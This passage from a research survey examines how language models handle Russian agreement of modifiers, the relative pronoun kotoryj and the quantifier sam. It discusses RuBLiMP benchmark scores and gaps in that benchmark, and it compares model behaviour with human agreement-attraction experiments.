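Leaving these constructions out of a test makes its scores cleaner, but the test then doesn't measure this part of the language. Táboas García and Wanner's score doesn't suit them either, because it rewards a model for giving one form as much of the probability as possible. A noun like *desjatok* can take a singular or a plural verb, and Aksenova found the plural in 28 per cent of her sentences with it. A model that gave the plural 28 per cent of the probability would match usage much better than one that gave it almost none, even though both prefer the singular. A test could compare models' probabilities with her counts, as long as it also matched word order and animacy, which affect the proportions.

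An average rating of 5 may mean that everyone finds a sentence slightly odd, or that most people accept it and a few reject it. A language model's probabilities are ambiguous in the same way, because the model learns from many writers. If it divides the probability between *vrach prishel* and *vrach prishla*, individual speakers may be unsure which to use, or they may each be quite sure but disagree. We could distinguish these cases only with individual ratings or texts sorted by writer.

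## Do models handle noun phrases, relative pronouns and the quantifier sam?

Models trained on enough Russian handle all three well. On the eight RuBLiMP sets that test them, ruGPT-3.5-13B preferred the grammatical sentence in 95.3 to 99.4 per cent of pairs, and people scored 98 to 100 per cent on samples from the same sets. Weaker models' scores varied far more between sets. Llama-7b, trained mostly on English, got 94.8 per cent of pairs right on the case of modifiers but only 22.5 per cent on the gender of *kotoryj* 'which', well below chance. This gap is a little surprising, because *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found that different kinds of Russian agreement engage some of the same units in a Gemma model.

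These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later results mostly concern agreement between subjects and verbs. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports that six models, most of them more recent, score between 94.1 and 98.6 per cent on the Russian part of MultiBLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs in 101 languages. But MultiBLiMP covers only agreement with the subject, as *BLiMP-RO* (2026) notes.

### Modifiers and nouns

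The modifier in RuBLiMP's noun-phrase sets can be an adjective, a participle, a numeral or a word such as 'this'. It usually comes right before its noun.

| Feature | Grammatical sentence | Wrong form | Features of the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | *No malen'kaja geroinja vashego naroda ostalas' tverda* 'But the little heroine of your people stood firm' | *malen'kie* (PL) | *geroinja* 'heroine' is F.SG.NOM |
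| Gender | *Titul luchshej komandy Anglii togo sezona takzhe otoshel «osam»* 'The title of England's best team of that season also went to the "Wasps"' | *toj* (F.SG) | *sezona* 'season' is M.SG.GEN |
| Case | *Zoloto bylo obnaruzheno v etom rajone v 1923 godu* 'Gold was discovered in this district in 1923' | *etogo* (GEN) | *rajone* 'district' is M.SG.LOC |

The next table gives the accuracy of seven models, with their type and size.

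| Model | Type | Parameters | Number | Gender | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3.5-13B | left-to-right | 13 billion | 98.6% | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| ruGPT-small | left-to-right | 125 million | 94.7% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| Bloom-7B | left-to-right | 7.1 billion | 83.8% | 80.1% | 90.0% |
| XLM-R-large | masked | 560 million | 94.7% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| ruRoBERTa | masked | 355 million | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |
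| mBERT (multilingual BERT) | masked | 177 million | 88.4% | 80.1% | 92.7% |
| ruBERT-base | masked | 178 million | 82.8% | 79.5% | 88.4% |

Case was the easiest feature for 21 of the 22 models that did clearly better than chance on RuBLiMP as a whole, probably because a model can also use the governing word to predict case. The preposition *v* 'in' takes the locative or the accusative, so *v etogo* is possible only before an animate noun in the accusative, as in *verit' v etogo cheloveka* 'to believe in this person'. A left-to-right model can therefore give *etogo* a low probability before it processes *rajone*. The case score thus partly measures government, which fits Corbett's view of case.

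Gender was harder than number for 20 of the 22 models, as it was with nominative subjects. This happened even though masculine and neuter modifiers have the same forms in the genitive, dative, instrumental and locative, which should make gender easier because a model only has to distinguish feminine nouns from the rest. For example, *togo* goes with both *sezona* 'season' (M) and *okna* 'window' (N).

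### Why does ruBERT do badly on easy pairs?

RuBERT-base scored 11 to 18 points below ruGPT-3.5-13B. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because ruGPT-small has fewer parameters than ruBERT-base and still beat it by 9.5 to 13.9 points.

The two families also score sentences differently, since ruBERT is a masked model and needs pseudo-perplexity. In principle, these pairs should be easy for a masked model. When it predicts *malen'kie* in the ungrammatical sentence, it can use the singular *geroinja*, and when it predicts *geroinja*, it can use the plural *malen'kie*. The mismatch lowers both words' probabilities, whereas in a left-to-right model it lowers only the second word's. But pseudo-perplexity can cancel this advantage when a word splits into several tokens, because the visible tokens make the hidden one easy to predict.

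The formula can't be the whole explanation, because XLM-R-large uses it too and did about as well as ruGPT-small. But the formula may interact with the way a particular model splits words. Comparing ruBERT-base with mBERT, a multilingual model of almost the same size, gives one reason to suspect this. With nominative subjects, ruBERT-base scored 91.7 per cent on number and mBERT only 79.2. In noun phrases, mBERT did better, scoring 88.4 per cent to ruBERT-base's 82.8. It would be odd for a model to learn number well enough to match a verb with its subject and then do worse than a weaker model on an adjective next to its noun.

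RuRoBERTa's scores are odd in a different way. It scored 97.0 per cent on gender, usually the hardest feature for models, but about 85 per cent on the two easier ones. A lack of grammatical knowledge is unlikely to produce that pattern, so the scoring method probably accounts for part of the gap. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one way would be to rescore the pairs with Kauf and Ivanova's correction for split words.

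Two sets in RuBLiMP provide separate evidence that models use a modifier to predict the form of its noun. In both sets, a noun has an ending from the wrong class of nouns, such as *zhurnali* for *zhurnale* 'magazine' (LOC). The noun stands alone in one set and has an agreeing modifier in the other. MGPT-13B, a multilingual left-to-right model, rejected the wrong ending in 92.3 per cent of pairs without a modifier and 97.3 per cent with one. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different sentences, but most models show the same difference.

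### What the noun-phrase sets leave out

The noun-phrase sets put a single modifier next to its noun, so a model that always matches the modifier to the nearest noun will pass, as it would with *The keys are old*. RuBLiMP has no noun-phrase set with attractors.

Russian has suitable sentences for one, because a participle can stand before its noun together with its own dependents:

*kuplennaja moim bratom lampa*
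'the lamp bought by my brother'

Here *kuplennaja* 'bought' is F.SG.NOM and matches *lampa*. The nearer noun, *bratom* 'brother', is M.SG.INS, so a model following the nearest-noun rule would score a masculine participle higher. RuBLiMP's rules allow participles as modifiers, and the sets may include a few such phrases, but they have no separate score. Each noun has only one modifier, so the sets also don't show whether a model can keep a series such as *eti tri novye lampy* 'these three new lamps' consistent.

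### Kotoryj takes its features from two places

A modifier gets all its features from one noun phrase, but *kotoryj* gets only number and gender from its head noun, and its case from its role in the relative clause. RuBLiMP's example for number shows how the two sources combine:

*Est' neskol'ko rastenij, kotorye mozhno najti tol'ko v Velikobritanii.*
'There are several plants that one can find only in Great Britain.'

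The head noun, *rastenij* 'plants', is genitive plural because *neskol'ko* 'several' governs that case. *Kotorye* is plural to agree with *rastenij*, but accusative because it is the object of *najti* 'find'. Plants count as inanimate in Russian, so the accusative plural has the same form as the nominative. With an animate noun such as 'students', the pronoun would be *kotorykh*, still accusative plural.

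A learner that copied all the features of *rastenij* would also incorrectly produce *kotorykh*. The wrong form in RuBLiMP is *kotoroe* (N.SG.ACC), which has the right case and the gender of *rastenie* 'plant', but the wrong number.

The next table shows the two sources separately. The head noun determines the column and the role in the relative clause determines the row.

| Role of the pronoun | Head *tekhnika* 'technique' (F.SG) | Head *metod* 'method' (M.SG) | Head *metody* 'methods' (PL) |
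|---|---|---|---|
| object of *izobrel* 'invented' (ACC) | *kotoruju* | *kotoryj* | *kotorye* |
| object of *pol'zuetsja* 'uses' (INS) | *kotoroj* | *kotorym* | *kotorymi* |
| after *bez* 'without' (GEN) | *kotoroj* | *kotorogo* | *kotorykh* |
| after *o* 'about' (LOC) | *kotoroj* | *kotorom* | *kotorykh* |

In the first two rows, the verb comes after the pronoun. A left-to-right model can check the pronoun's number and gender against the head noun immediately, but it can't check the case until it reaches the verb. In the last two rows, the preposition comes before the pronoun, so both the head noun and the preposition are available when the model predicts the pronoun.

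RuBLiMP changes only the relative pronoun's number and gender, so its case is the same in both sentences of a pair, and a model can choose between them from the head noun alone. Passing doesn't show that the model has combined the noun's gender and number with the case required by the relative clause. A suitable test would compare *Tekhnika, kotoruju on izobrel* 'The technique that he invented' with *Tekhnika, kotoraja on izobrel*, where the pronoun wrongly matches the noun's nominative case as well as its gender and number.

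RuBLiMP now skips relative clauses in which *kotoryj* is the subject, although they are very common. It could also cover these by changing both the pronoun and the verb. In *lampa, kotoryj pogas* 'the lamp that went out', the masculine pronoun and verb agree with each other, so the only error is that the pronoun does not agree with the feminine noun *lampa*.

### Scores far below chance

RuBLiMP's example for gender is *Tekhnika, kotoruju on izobrel, poluchila nazvanie «skul'ptura sveta»* 'The technique that he invented got the name "sculpture of light"'. The wrong form is *kotoryj* (M.SG), which does not match the gender of *tekhnika* (F.SG). The table gives accuracy on both features for ten models. It includes RemBERT and mDeBERTa, two of the three models that were near or below chance on RuBLiMP overall, because their scores are informative here.

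| Model | Number | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3.5-13B | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| SambaLingo | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| XLM-R-large | 89.8% | 96.5% |
| mBERT | 82.3% | 90.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama-13b | 78.5% | 33.5% |
| distil-mBERT | 74.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama-7b | 74.2% | 22.5% |
| mDeBERTa | 65.4% | 85.3% |
| RemBERT | 45.3% | 18.8% |

Taktasheva and colleagues treat this kind of agreement as one of the structural phenomena on which multilingual models do worst. However, a model that could not identify the head noun should have trouble with number as well as gender, and Llama-7b was right on 74.2 per cent of the number pairs but only 22.5 per cent of the gender pairs. A model that had not learned gender and had no other preference would score about 50 per cent on the gender pairs, so something else must lead Llama-7b to prefer the wrong form in most of them.

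The last two rows suggest that the test set itself is unbalanced. RemBERT and mDeBERTa show little sign of having learned Russian grammar anywhere in RuBLiMP, yet one scored 18.8 per cent on the gender of *kotoryj* and the other 85.3. If the correct and incorrect pronouns differed only in grammar, both models should have scored near 50. So in most pairs the two forms must also differ in some other way that affects the models' scores.

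Frequency is one possible explanation. *Kotoryj* is much more common than *kotoruju*, so a model biased towards common forms would fail on the sentence about the technique. It would also fail on most of the set if most of the head nouns are feminine, though one example isn't enough to establish that they are.

Token splitting is another possible cause, because the forms of *kotoryj* differ in length and a model may split them into different numbers of tokens. This could raise or lower the score. It can't be the only cause, because Distil-mBERT is a compressed copy of mBERT with the same list of tokens. Both models split every pronoun in the same way, but Distil-mBERT scored 30.0 per cent and mBERT scored 90.4 per cent. Perhaps some bias affects both models, and mBERT has learned enough about gender to overcome it.

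SambaLingo, a version of Llama with extra Russian tokens and further training on Russian, scored 98.4 per cent. This shows how much the score can change without a change in the basic design, but not whether the training or the tokens made the difference.

Both explanations are untested. To test them, one could group the 1,000 pairs by the gender of the head noun and by the number of tokens in each form, and compare the error rates.

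A lopsided set can also raise scores. Sixteen of the 22 better models did better on the gender of *kotoryj* than on its number, the reverse of what happens with predicates and noun phrases. XLM-R-large scored 96.5 per cent on gender and 89.8 on number. It may have learned the gender of relative pronouns very well, or the bias that lowers Llama's score may raise its own. The number scores are probably the safer guide to how well these models match *kotoryj* with its head.

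### Which noun is the head?

The nearest noun before *kotoryj* isn't always its head, and sometimes only the pronoun's form identifies the right one:

*brosh' iz muzeja, kotoruju on ljubit*
'the brooch from the museum that he loves' (he loves the brooch)

*brosh' iz muzeja, kotoryj on ljubit*
'the brooch from the museum that he loves' (he loves the museum)

*Brosh'* is feminine and *muzej* is masculine. The two phrases differ in one feature of one word, but both are grammatical, so they can't form a minimal pair. RuBLiMP's published rules don't include a check for a second noun that would fit the altered pronoun. Such cases can't be frequent, because the students accepted about 95 per cent of the sample for gender.

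If both nouns have the same gender and number, agreement can't identify the head. *TAPE* (Taktasheva, Shavrina and colleagues 2022), a group of language tasks for Russian, includes sentences of this type, such as *Brosh' iz Pompei, kotoraja perezhila veka* 'A brooch from Pompeii that has survived the centuries', in which both nouns are F.SG. For each sentence, the model is given one of the nouns and has to predict whether the pronoun refers to it. To collect the sentences, the researchers listed 11 constructions that are ambiguous in this way, searched the Russian National Corpus for them and checked the results by hand. The task measures whether a model can use meaning and general knowledge where the endings don't help, so it complements an agreement test but can't replace one.

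A set with both a head noun and an attractor before *kotoryj* would be more useful for testing agreement. The meaning of each sentence would have to exclude the attractor as the antecedent, as in *pis'mo iz muzeja, kotoroe on napisal* 'the letter from the museum that he wrote'. *Pis'mo* is neuter and *muzej* is masculine, and a person can write a letter but not a museum.

### Sam can stand apart from its noun

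English *himself* can be next to the noun it emphasises, as in *The director himself opened the door*, or later in the sentence, as in *The director opened the door himself*. Russian *sam* can be placed similarly, but it must match its noun. Baykov (2020), in *Case on Floating Quantifiers in Russian Infinitival Clauses*, quotes *On ezdit tuda sam* 'He goes there himself'. Here *sam* is masculine, singular and nominative like *on* 'he', although two words separate them.

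This makes it difficult to collect test sentences automatically. A parser of the kind RuBLiMP uses links each word to just one other word. In a sentence like Baykov's, it would normally link *sam* to the verb, so nothing in the analysis connects *sam* with *on*. RuBLiMP's rule therefore has to search the clause for a single subject or object that matches.

The requirement of a single match removes the sentences in which structure matters most. Consider this example:

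*On khvastalsja bratom pered samim direktorom.*
'He was boasting about his brother in front of the director himself.'

*Samim* is M.SG.INS, and so are *bratom* 'brother' and *direktorom* 'director'. A reader knows from its position after *pered* 'in front of' that *samim* modifies *direktorom*. If *direktorom* became the plural *direktorami*, the sentence would be ungrammatical, but *samim* would still have the same features as *bratom*. A model that only checked whether some noun in the clause matched *sam* would miss the error. RuBLiMP drops such sentences, so a model can usually pass using only that check.

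The published examples are easier still:

| Feature | Grammatical sentence | Change | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | *Informatsiju podtverdili i v samoj shkole* 'They confirmed the information at the school itself too' | *shkole* becomes *shkolakh* (PL) | *samoj* and *shkole* are F.SG.LOC |
| Gender | *Pri etom samo povestvovanie nikuda vas ne gonit* 'Yet the narrative itself does not rush you anywhere' | *samo* becomes *sama* (F) | *samo* and *povestvovanie* are N.SG.NOM |
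| Case | *Ego samogo uzhe malo kto priznaet avtoritetom* 'Hardly anyone now recognises the man himself as an authority' | *samogo* becomes *samomu* (DAT) | *samogo* and *ego* 'him' are M.SG.ACC |

In all three, *sam* stands right next to its noun or pronoun, as in the example about the company boss, so these sentences test much the same structure as the noun-phrase sets. The rules also allow *sam* in other positions, but Taktasheva and colleagues don't report how many pairs have it there or how accurate the models were on them. Grouping the pairs by the distance between *sam* and its noun or pronoun would show whether the models are still accurate when the two are separated.

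A rule that changes the case of *sam* can produce another correct sentence instead of an error. *Ja ego sam videl* means 'I saw him myself', said by a man, and *Ja ego samogo videl* means 'I saw the man himself'. The sentences differ only in the case of *sam*, which matches *ja* 'I' in the first and *ego* 'him' in the second. Such cases must be rare in practice, since the students accepted 98 per cent of the sample from the case set.

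| Model | Number | Gender | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3.5-13B | 98.1% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| ruGPT-medium | 93.6% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| ruGPT-large | 93.0% | 83.3% | 96.2% |
| SambaLingo | 83.2% | 97.6% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.9% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| Bloom-7B | 80.8% | 64.5% | 80.8% |
| Llama-7b | 87.0% | 54.3% | 75.0% |

Llama-7b was close to chance on gender but scored 87.0 per cent on number. One reason may be that the sentences in a number pair can differ in the form of the noun, as in the example about the school, and a model can then succeed by preferring a singular noun after *v samoj*. The sentences in a gender pair have to differ in *sam* itself, because a noun's gender is fixed.

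The gender scores again look unreliable as a measure of grammar. RuGPT-large has twice as many parameters as ruGPT-medium and was trained on the same kinds of text, but it scored 13 points lower on gender. On nominative subjects, the two models scored within a point of each other on all three features. It seems unlikely that the larger model failed to learn the gender of one common word, so it would be worth checking first whether the models split *sam*, *sama* and *samo* into tokens differently.

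These sets cover less than their name suggests. Linguists use "floating quantifier" mainly for words such as *vse* 'all', as in *Gosti vse ushli* 'The guests have all left'. Baykov also applies the term to *sam* and *odin* in the sense 'alone', while other linguists call these two semipredicatives. RuBLiMP tests neither *vse* nor *odin*.

### A dative with no visible source

In every example so far, *sam* has the case of a noun or pronoun in the same clause. With an infinitive it can be dative when the sentence contains no dative noun at all. Baykov gives this example:

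*On poprosil menja samomu oplatit' poezdku.*
'He asked me to pay for the journey myself.'

*Samomu* is masculine singular dative, but *menja* 'me', which refers to the same person, is accusative. The usual explanation is that *samomu* agrees with the understood subject of the infinitive *oplatit'* 'to pay' (the person who pays). Many syntacticians treat this as a silent subject with its own grammatical features.

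The dative is a natural case for such a subject. The visible subject of a Russian infinitive is dative, as in *Chto mne delat'?* 'What am I to do?', with *mne* 'me' (DAT). Efremov (2020) argues that this subject occupies the same position as the nominative subject of an ordinary clause, and that the dative is the default case for subjects of infinitives. However, most infinitives inside a larger sentence can't have a visible subject. According to *Licensing of DP/PRO embedded subjects in Russian*, such an infinitive can have one only if the higher clause contains no visible noun that could identify the infinitive's subject.

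The silent subject doesn't always show its own case. In *Vanja khochet prijti odin* 'Vanya wants to come alone', *odin* is nominative, like *Vanja*. In *Irena poprosila Igorja idti odnogo* 'Irene asked Igor to go alone', *odnogo* is accusative, like *Igorja*. So *sam* or *odin* can have either the case of the visible noun or an independent dative. Baykov collected examples from the internet to find out where each pattern occurs.

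| Visible noun that identifies the silent subject | Case of *sam* or *odin* | Example with the dative |
|---|---|---|
| subject (NOM) | nominative or dative | *Khochu samomu pomenjat' zamok na dveri* 'I want to change the lock on the door myself' |
| direct object (ACC) | accusative or dative | *On poprosil menja samomu oplatit' poezdku* 'He asked me to pay for the journey myself' |
| object of an idiom such as 'a toad strangles me' (ACC) | dative only | *Menja zhaba dushit samomu vse delat'* 'I really don't want to do it all myself' |
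| noun after a preposition | dative only | *Emir potreboval ot sultana samomu raspravit'sja s migrantami* 'The emir demanded that the sultan deal with the migrants himself' |

In the first example the subject 'I' is itself left out, as often happens in Russian, and the verb *khochu* 'I want' identifies it.

The first row is the controversial one, because most linguists since the 1970s had held that only the nominative is possible when the two subjects are the same person. Baykov found datives with verbs meaning 'want', 'hope', 'decide', 'refuse' and 'hate', and a few with 'begin', but none with *moch'* 'can' or *dolzhen* 'must'.

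Baykov proposes that infinitive clauses come in two sizes. The larger kind assigns case independently of the main clause, and its subject gets the dative. The smaller kind depends on the main clause, so its subject takes the case of the visible noun. As evidence, he notes that the dative often adds a meaning like 'manage to' or 'have to'. For example, *Nadejus' samomu popast' sjuda eshche raz* 'I hope to get here myself once again' is close to 'I hope that I'll manage to get here'. The proposal covers the examples, but it is rather permissive, since most verbs have to allow both sizes of clause. Baykov accepts this in order to cover what people actually write.

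The silent subject can also differ from the visible noun in number. In an example that Baykov takes from earlier work, *Predsedatel' predpochel sobrat'sja vsem v shest'* 'The chair preferred for everyone to gather at six', *vsem* 'all' is plural and dative. Neither feature can come from *predsedatel'* 'chair', which is singular and nominative. The silent subject of *sobrat'sja* 'gather' is plural because the chair is only one of the people who gather.

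RuBLiMP can't include these sentences, because its rule requires a visible noun in the same case as *sam*. No other test of language models appears to cover them either. The closest, *The Curious Case of Control* (2022), examines whether models can work out who is meant to act in English sentences with *promise* and *tell*. If Anna tells Igor to leave, Igor should leave, but if Anna promises Igor to leave, Anna should. Children between five and ten often get *promise* wrong, apparently because they choose the nearer noun. English doesn't mark this on any word, so a researcher has to ask the model who should leave.

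In Russian, the form of *odin* can mark it, which would allow a test with minimal pairs. The pairs shouldn't contrast the dative with another case, because speakers disagree. Some of those Baykov consulted rejected *samomu* in the sentence about the journey, others rejected the accusative in the one about Igor, and others, including Baykov, accepted both. Sentences of this kind are also so rare that he had to search the internet instead of the Russian National Corpus, so a model may have had few to learn from. A contrast in gender would avoid the disagreement:

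| Sentence | Who goes | Better form | Worse form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anna poprosila Igorja pojti …* 'Anna asked Igor to go alone' | Igor | *odnomu* (M.SG.DAT) | *odnoj* (F.SG.DAT) |
| *Anna obeshchala Igorju pojti …* 'Anna promised Igor to go alone' | Anna | *odnoj* (F.SG.DAT) | *odnomu* (M.SG.DAT) |

Both forms in each pair are dative, so a speaker who dislikes the dative here should dislike it equally in both sentences and still prefer the right gender. The pair with *poprosila* 'asked' is easier because Igor, the one who goes, is also the nearer noun. In the pair with *obeshchala* 'promised', the wrong form *odnomu* matches *Igorju* in number, gender and case, so a model can reject it only by identifying Anna as the one who goes.

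## Do models make the same agreement errors as people?

People make attraction errors on some sentences with an attractor and hardly ever on others. English speakers make errors like *The key to the cabinets are rusty*, where the subject is singular and the attractor plural, far more often than errors like *The keys to the cabinet is rusty*. Slioussar and Malko report the same asymmetry for number in every language studied. A program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get both sentences wrong, so a model can make as many errors as people without making the same ones.

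Nearness to the verb doesn't explain people's errors either. In one English experiment, participants produced questions like *Are the helicopter for the flights safe?*, where the verb comes before both nouns and agrees with *flights*, the farther one.

### Measuring attraction

In a sentence-completion experiment, participants finish a sentence aloud from a beginning such as *The key to the cabinets*, and researchers count the agreement errors. In a judgement experiment, participants decide whether a sentence is acceptable, or whether a word could come next. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) compares a model with people who judged whether *open* could follow *The drawer with the handles really*. The correct form is *opens*, which agrees with *drawer*. If more people accept *open* with *handles* than with *handle*, the plural noun has misled them.

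Reading experiments are less direct. In self-paced reading, dashes hide every word of a sentence, and each press of the space bar uncovers one word and hides the one before it. People slow down when they reach a verb that doesn't agree. With an attractor that matches the wrong verb, they slow down less, as if the sentence were nearly correct. The size of the effect is a difference between two slowdowns:

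attraction = (wrong verb − right verb, without an attractor) − (wrong verb − right verb, with an attractor)

Subtracting the time for the right verb matters because some nouns, including plurals, take longer to process for reasons unrelated to agreement.

### Gender errors in Russian

Lorimor and colleagues tested Russian speakers in 2008, varying both number and gender. Participants saw and heard a predicate, then saw a subject, and had to combine them into a spoken sentence. According to Slioussar and Malko, only seven (0.6 per cent) of the 1,155 answers that required gender agreement contained a gender error. Lorimor and colleagues concluded that Russian has no gender attraction.

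Slioussar and Malko nearly reached the same result. The six people in their pilot experiment made no attraction errors. For the main experiment, they put participants under time pressure. Each of the 30 speakers saw a predicate and then a subject, for 0.8 seconds each, and had to say the whole sentence quickly while a counter ran. Half the predicates had the wrong gender, which the speaker had to correct. All the attractors had the same form in the accusative and the nominative, which earlier work on Slovak had found to increase errors.

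This time speakers made 77 gender errors, in 5.4 per cent of their answers. In 64 of these errors the predicate matched the attractor, but in 53 of those 64 the speaker had just seen the wrong predicate and failed to change it. The task therefore measures both how people speak and how well they notice a mistake.

Slioussar and Malko also ran three self-paced reading experiments, with 44, 32 and 36 people after exclusions. The table combines the results.

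| Head noun | Attractor | Attraction errors in 180 spoken answers | Attraction in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | feminine | 22 | no |
| masculine | neuter | 12 | no |
| feminine | masculine | 11 | yes |
| neuter | masculine | 19 | yes |
| feminine | neuter | not tested | yes |
| neuter | feminine | not tested | yes |

Speakers made the most errors on phrases like *retsept na maz'* 'prescription for ointment', where the head *retsept* is masculine and the attractor *maz'* is feminine. Readers showed no attraction on such phrases. Slioussar and Malko discovered that the attractors in the first reading experiment had not been equally frequent, but the second experiment confirmed the result.

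The ranking of the spoken errors is fairly uncertain. The difference between 22 and 11 is only just significant, and the difference between 12 and 19 is not significant. The reading results are more consistent, and Slioussar and Malko conclude from them that the head's gender matters more than the attractor's. This goes against the usual explanation for number agreement, that plural attractors are especially disruptive.

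### Why a look-alike form misleads

Slioussar found in 2018 that number attraction in Russian depends on the attractor's form. Slioussar and colleagues illustrate the result with these subjects, all of which are singular:

| Subject | Form of the attractor | Looks like a nominative plural? | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ssylka na dokumenty* 'reference to documents' | ACC.PL | yes | strongest |
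| *material dlja stat'i* 'material for the article' | GEN.SG | yes | weaker |
| *material dlja statej* 'material for articles' | GEN.PL | no | none found |

Surprisingly, people were more likely to accept or produce a plural verb after the phrase in the second row, which contains nothing plural, than after the plural *statej*.

*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu 2026) describes a possible explanation, a theory called cue-based retrieval. A reader stores each noun in memory with its features. A singular subject leads the reader to expect a singular verb, and if one comes, nothing goes wrong. An unexpected plural verb such as *byli* 'were' makes the reader search memory again for a noun that is both nominative and plural. After *ssylka na dokumenty*, no noun fits completely. *Ssylka* is nominative but singular. *Dokumenty* is plural,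 and since its form could also be nominative, the reader may have stored it as both nominative and accusative. The reader sometimes retrieves *dokumenty* and doesn't notice the error. *Statej* is plural but can't be nominative, so it fits less well.

In the main rival theory, the error happens earlier, when the reader or speaker assigns a number to the whole subject phrase. For example, the plural of *dokumenty* might spread to the phrase around it. Slioussar and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the attractor's case would matter. The rival theory also predicts that correct sentences will sometimes seem wrong, because the reader has already given the subject the wrong number before reaching the verb. Neither Slioussar and colleagues nor Slioussar and Malko found any sign of this effect in Russian gender agreement.

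Slioussar and colleagues then tested syncretism with gender. In their first experiment, 78 people read sentences such as *Nagruzka na sektor byla snizhena posle otmeny naloga* 'The burden on the sector was reduced after the cancellation of the tax'. The head *nagruzka* 'burden' is feminine, and the ungrammatical version had the masculine predicate *byl snizhen*. The attractor was the masculine *sektor* 'sector', which other participants saw replaced by the feminine *otrasl'* 'industry'. A second experiment, with 82 people, compared heads such as *otsenka* 'grade', which can only be nominative, with heads such as *rech'* 'speech', which has the same form in the accusative.

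The table gives the slowdown on the adjective or participle in milliseconds, calculated from the average reading times.

| Example with a masculine attractor | Could the attractor be nominative? | Could the head be accusative? | Slowdown after a feminine noun | Slowdown after the attractor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nagruzka na sektor* 'burden on the sector' | yes | no | 78 | 33 | 45 |
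| *vyboina v asfal'te* 'pothole in the asphalt' | no | no | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| *perepiska s prijatelem* 'correspondence with a friend' | no | no | 91 | 94 | −3 |
| *otsenka za semestr* 'grade for the semester' | yes | no | 94 | 56 | 38 |
| *rech' pro etiket* 'speech about etiquette' | yes | yes | 106 | 16 | 90 |

The first and fourth rows, which come from different experiments with the same combination of forms, agree well. Attraction was not significant in the second and third rows. The 23 milliseconds in the second row could still reflect a small effect, but a direct comparison confirmed that attraction was larger with attractors like *sektor*.

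The last row is harder to explain with cue-based retrieval. Both *rech'* and *otsenka* are nominative, so a search for a nominative noun should find them equally easily, even though *rech'* could be accusative in another sentence. Slioussar and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous form creates uncertainty about the noun's role, which makes readers more likely to retrieve the attractor instead. Russian sentences can begin with an object, so a reader who sees *rech'* at the start can't be quite sure that it is the subject. This explanation sounds reasonable, but it was added to the theory after the results were known.

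### Where the human studies conflict

Avetisyan and colleagues (2020) found that case made no difference to attraction in Armenian. They used relative clauses meaning 'the painters that the sculptor ignored' with a wrongly plural verb, and attraction was as strong when 'painters' was accusative as when it was nominative. They also questioned the Russian number results, because the attractors with ambiguous forms were different words from the unambiguous ones and might have been more closely related in meaning to their heads.

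Slioussar and colleagues reply with the pair *stat'i* and *statej*. Both are forms of the same noun after the same preposition, so the choice of words can't explain why the singular form misleads more than the plural. That seems a good answer for Russian, but their explanation of the Armenian result is more speculative. They argue that the attractor there is the relative pronoun 'that', which is accusative in both versions of the sentence, so the case of 'painters' has no effect. But then an unmistakably accusative word causes attraction, which shouldn't happen if the search is for a nominative. They suggest that objects may be stronger attractors than nouns inside the subject, perhaps because verbs in many languages agree with objects. Nobody has yet compared the two positions within a single language that marks case.

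Results from other languages also conflict. In Turk and Neu's summary, syncretism increases attraction in English, German and Slovak, makes no difference in Turkish, and reduces errors in French. Slovak speakers made a significant number of errors only when both nouns were ambiguous, whereas an ambiguous attractor was enough for Russian readers. One untested proposal is that speakers of some languages rely on endings to find the subject, while speakers of others rely more on word order or meaning.

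### RuBLiMP's attractor sets

RuBLiMP has one attractor set for number and one for gender. Taktasheva and colleagues write that adding an attractor can lower accuracy by up to 10 points, and name Bloom, SambaLingo and mGPT as examples. Their detailed scores are more mixed. The table compares the attractor sets with the ordinary sets for nominative subjects.

| Model | Number, ordinary | Number, attractor | Gender, ordinary | Gender, attractor |
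|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruBERT-base | 91.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| ruGPT-large | 92.2% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| ruGPT-3.5-13B | 96.0% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 94.9% |
| SambaLingo | 86.6% | 87.6% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| mGPT-1.3B | 88.6% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Bloom-1b7 | 80.9% | 75.1% | 70.5% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.4% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |

Excluding the three models that score near chance, 14 of the remaining 22 do worse on number agreement when there is an attractor. The largest drop is 5.8 points, for Bloom-1b7. On gender agreement, 17 of the 22 do better with an attractor, including every Russian model. SambaLingo does better with an attractor on both number and gender. Drops of ten points or more appear only if one compares the attractor sets with the sets for genitive and clausal subjects. Those sets are easier because the predicate always takes the default form.

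A misleading noun is unlikely to help, and the sentences in the ordinary and attractor sets differ in several ways besides the attractor. The subject in an attractor set may be a clause, and then the predicate again takes the default form. The subject must also contain a second noun, which probably makes the sentences longer, and Taktasheva and colleagues found that models do better on longer sentences.

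The wrong sentences also differ. In the attractor sets, the rules always change the predicate to match the attractor, whereas in the ordinary number set they can change the subject instead. This difference could raise or lower the number scores. It matters little for gender, because a noun's gender is fixed and the predicate is normally the only word the rules can change.

Another problem with using these sets to test for human-like errors is that many of their sentences may not produce attraction in people. The published example for number has the attractor *jazykov* 'languages', a genitive plural that can't be nominative. *Statej* has the same case and number, and people showed no attraction to it. In the example for gender, the attractor *sela* 'village' is also genitive, and its nominative singular would be *selo*. Nouns that depend on other nouns are very often genitive in Russian, so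 much of both sets may be like these examples. A model that scores equally well with and without such attractors may be unaffected by them for the same reason as people, or for a different one.

A cleaner test would keep the sentence the same and change only the attractor, as the reading experiments do. It would also separate the results for singular and plural subjects, because people make errors mainly with singular subjects.

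### What happens during training

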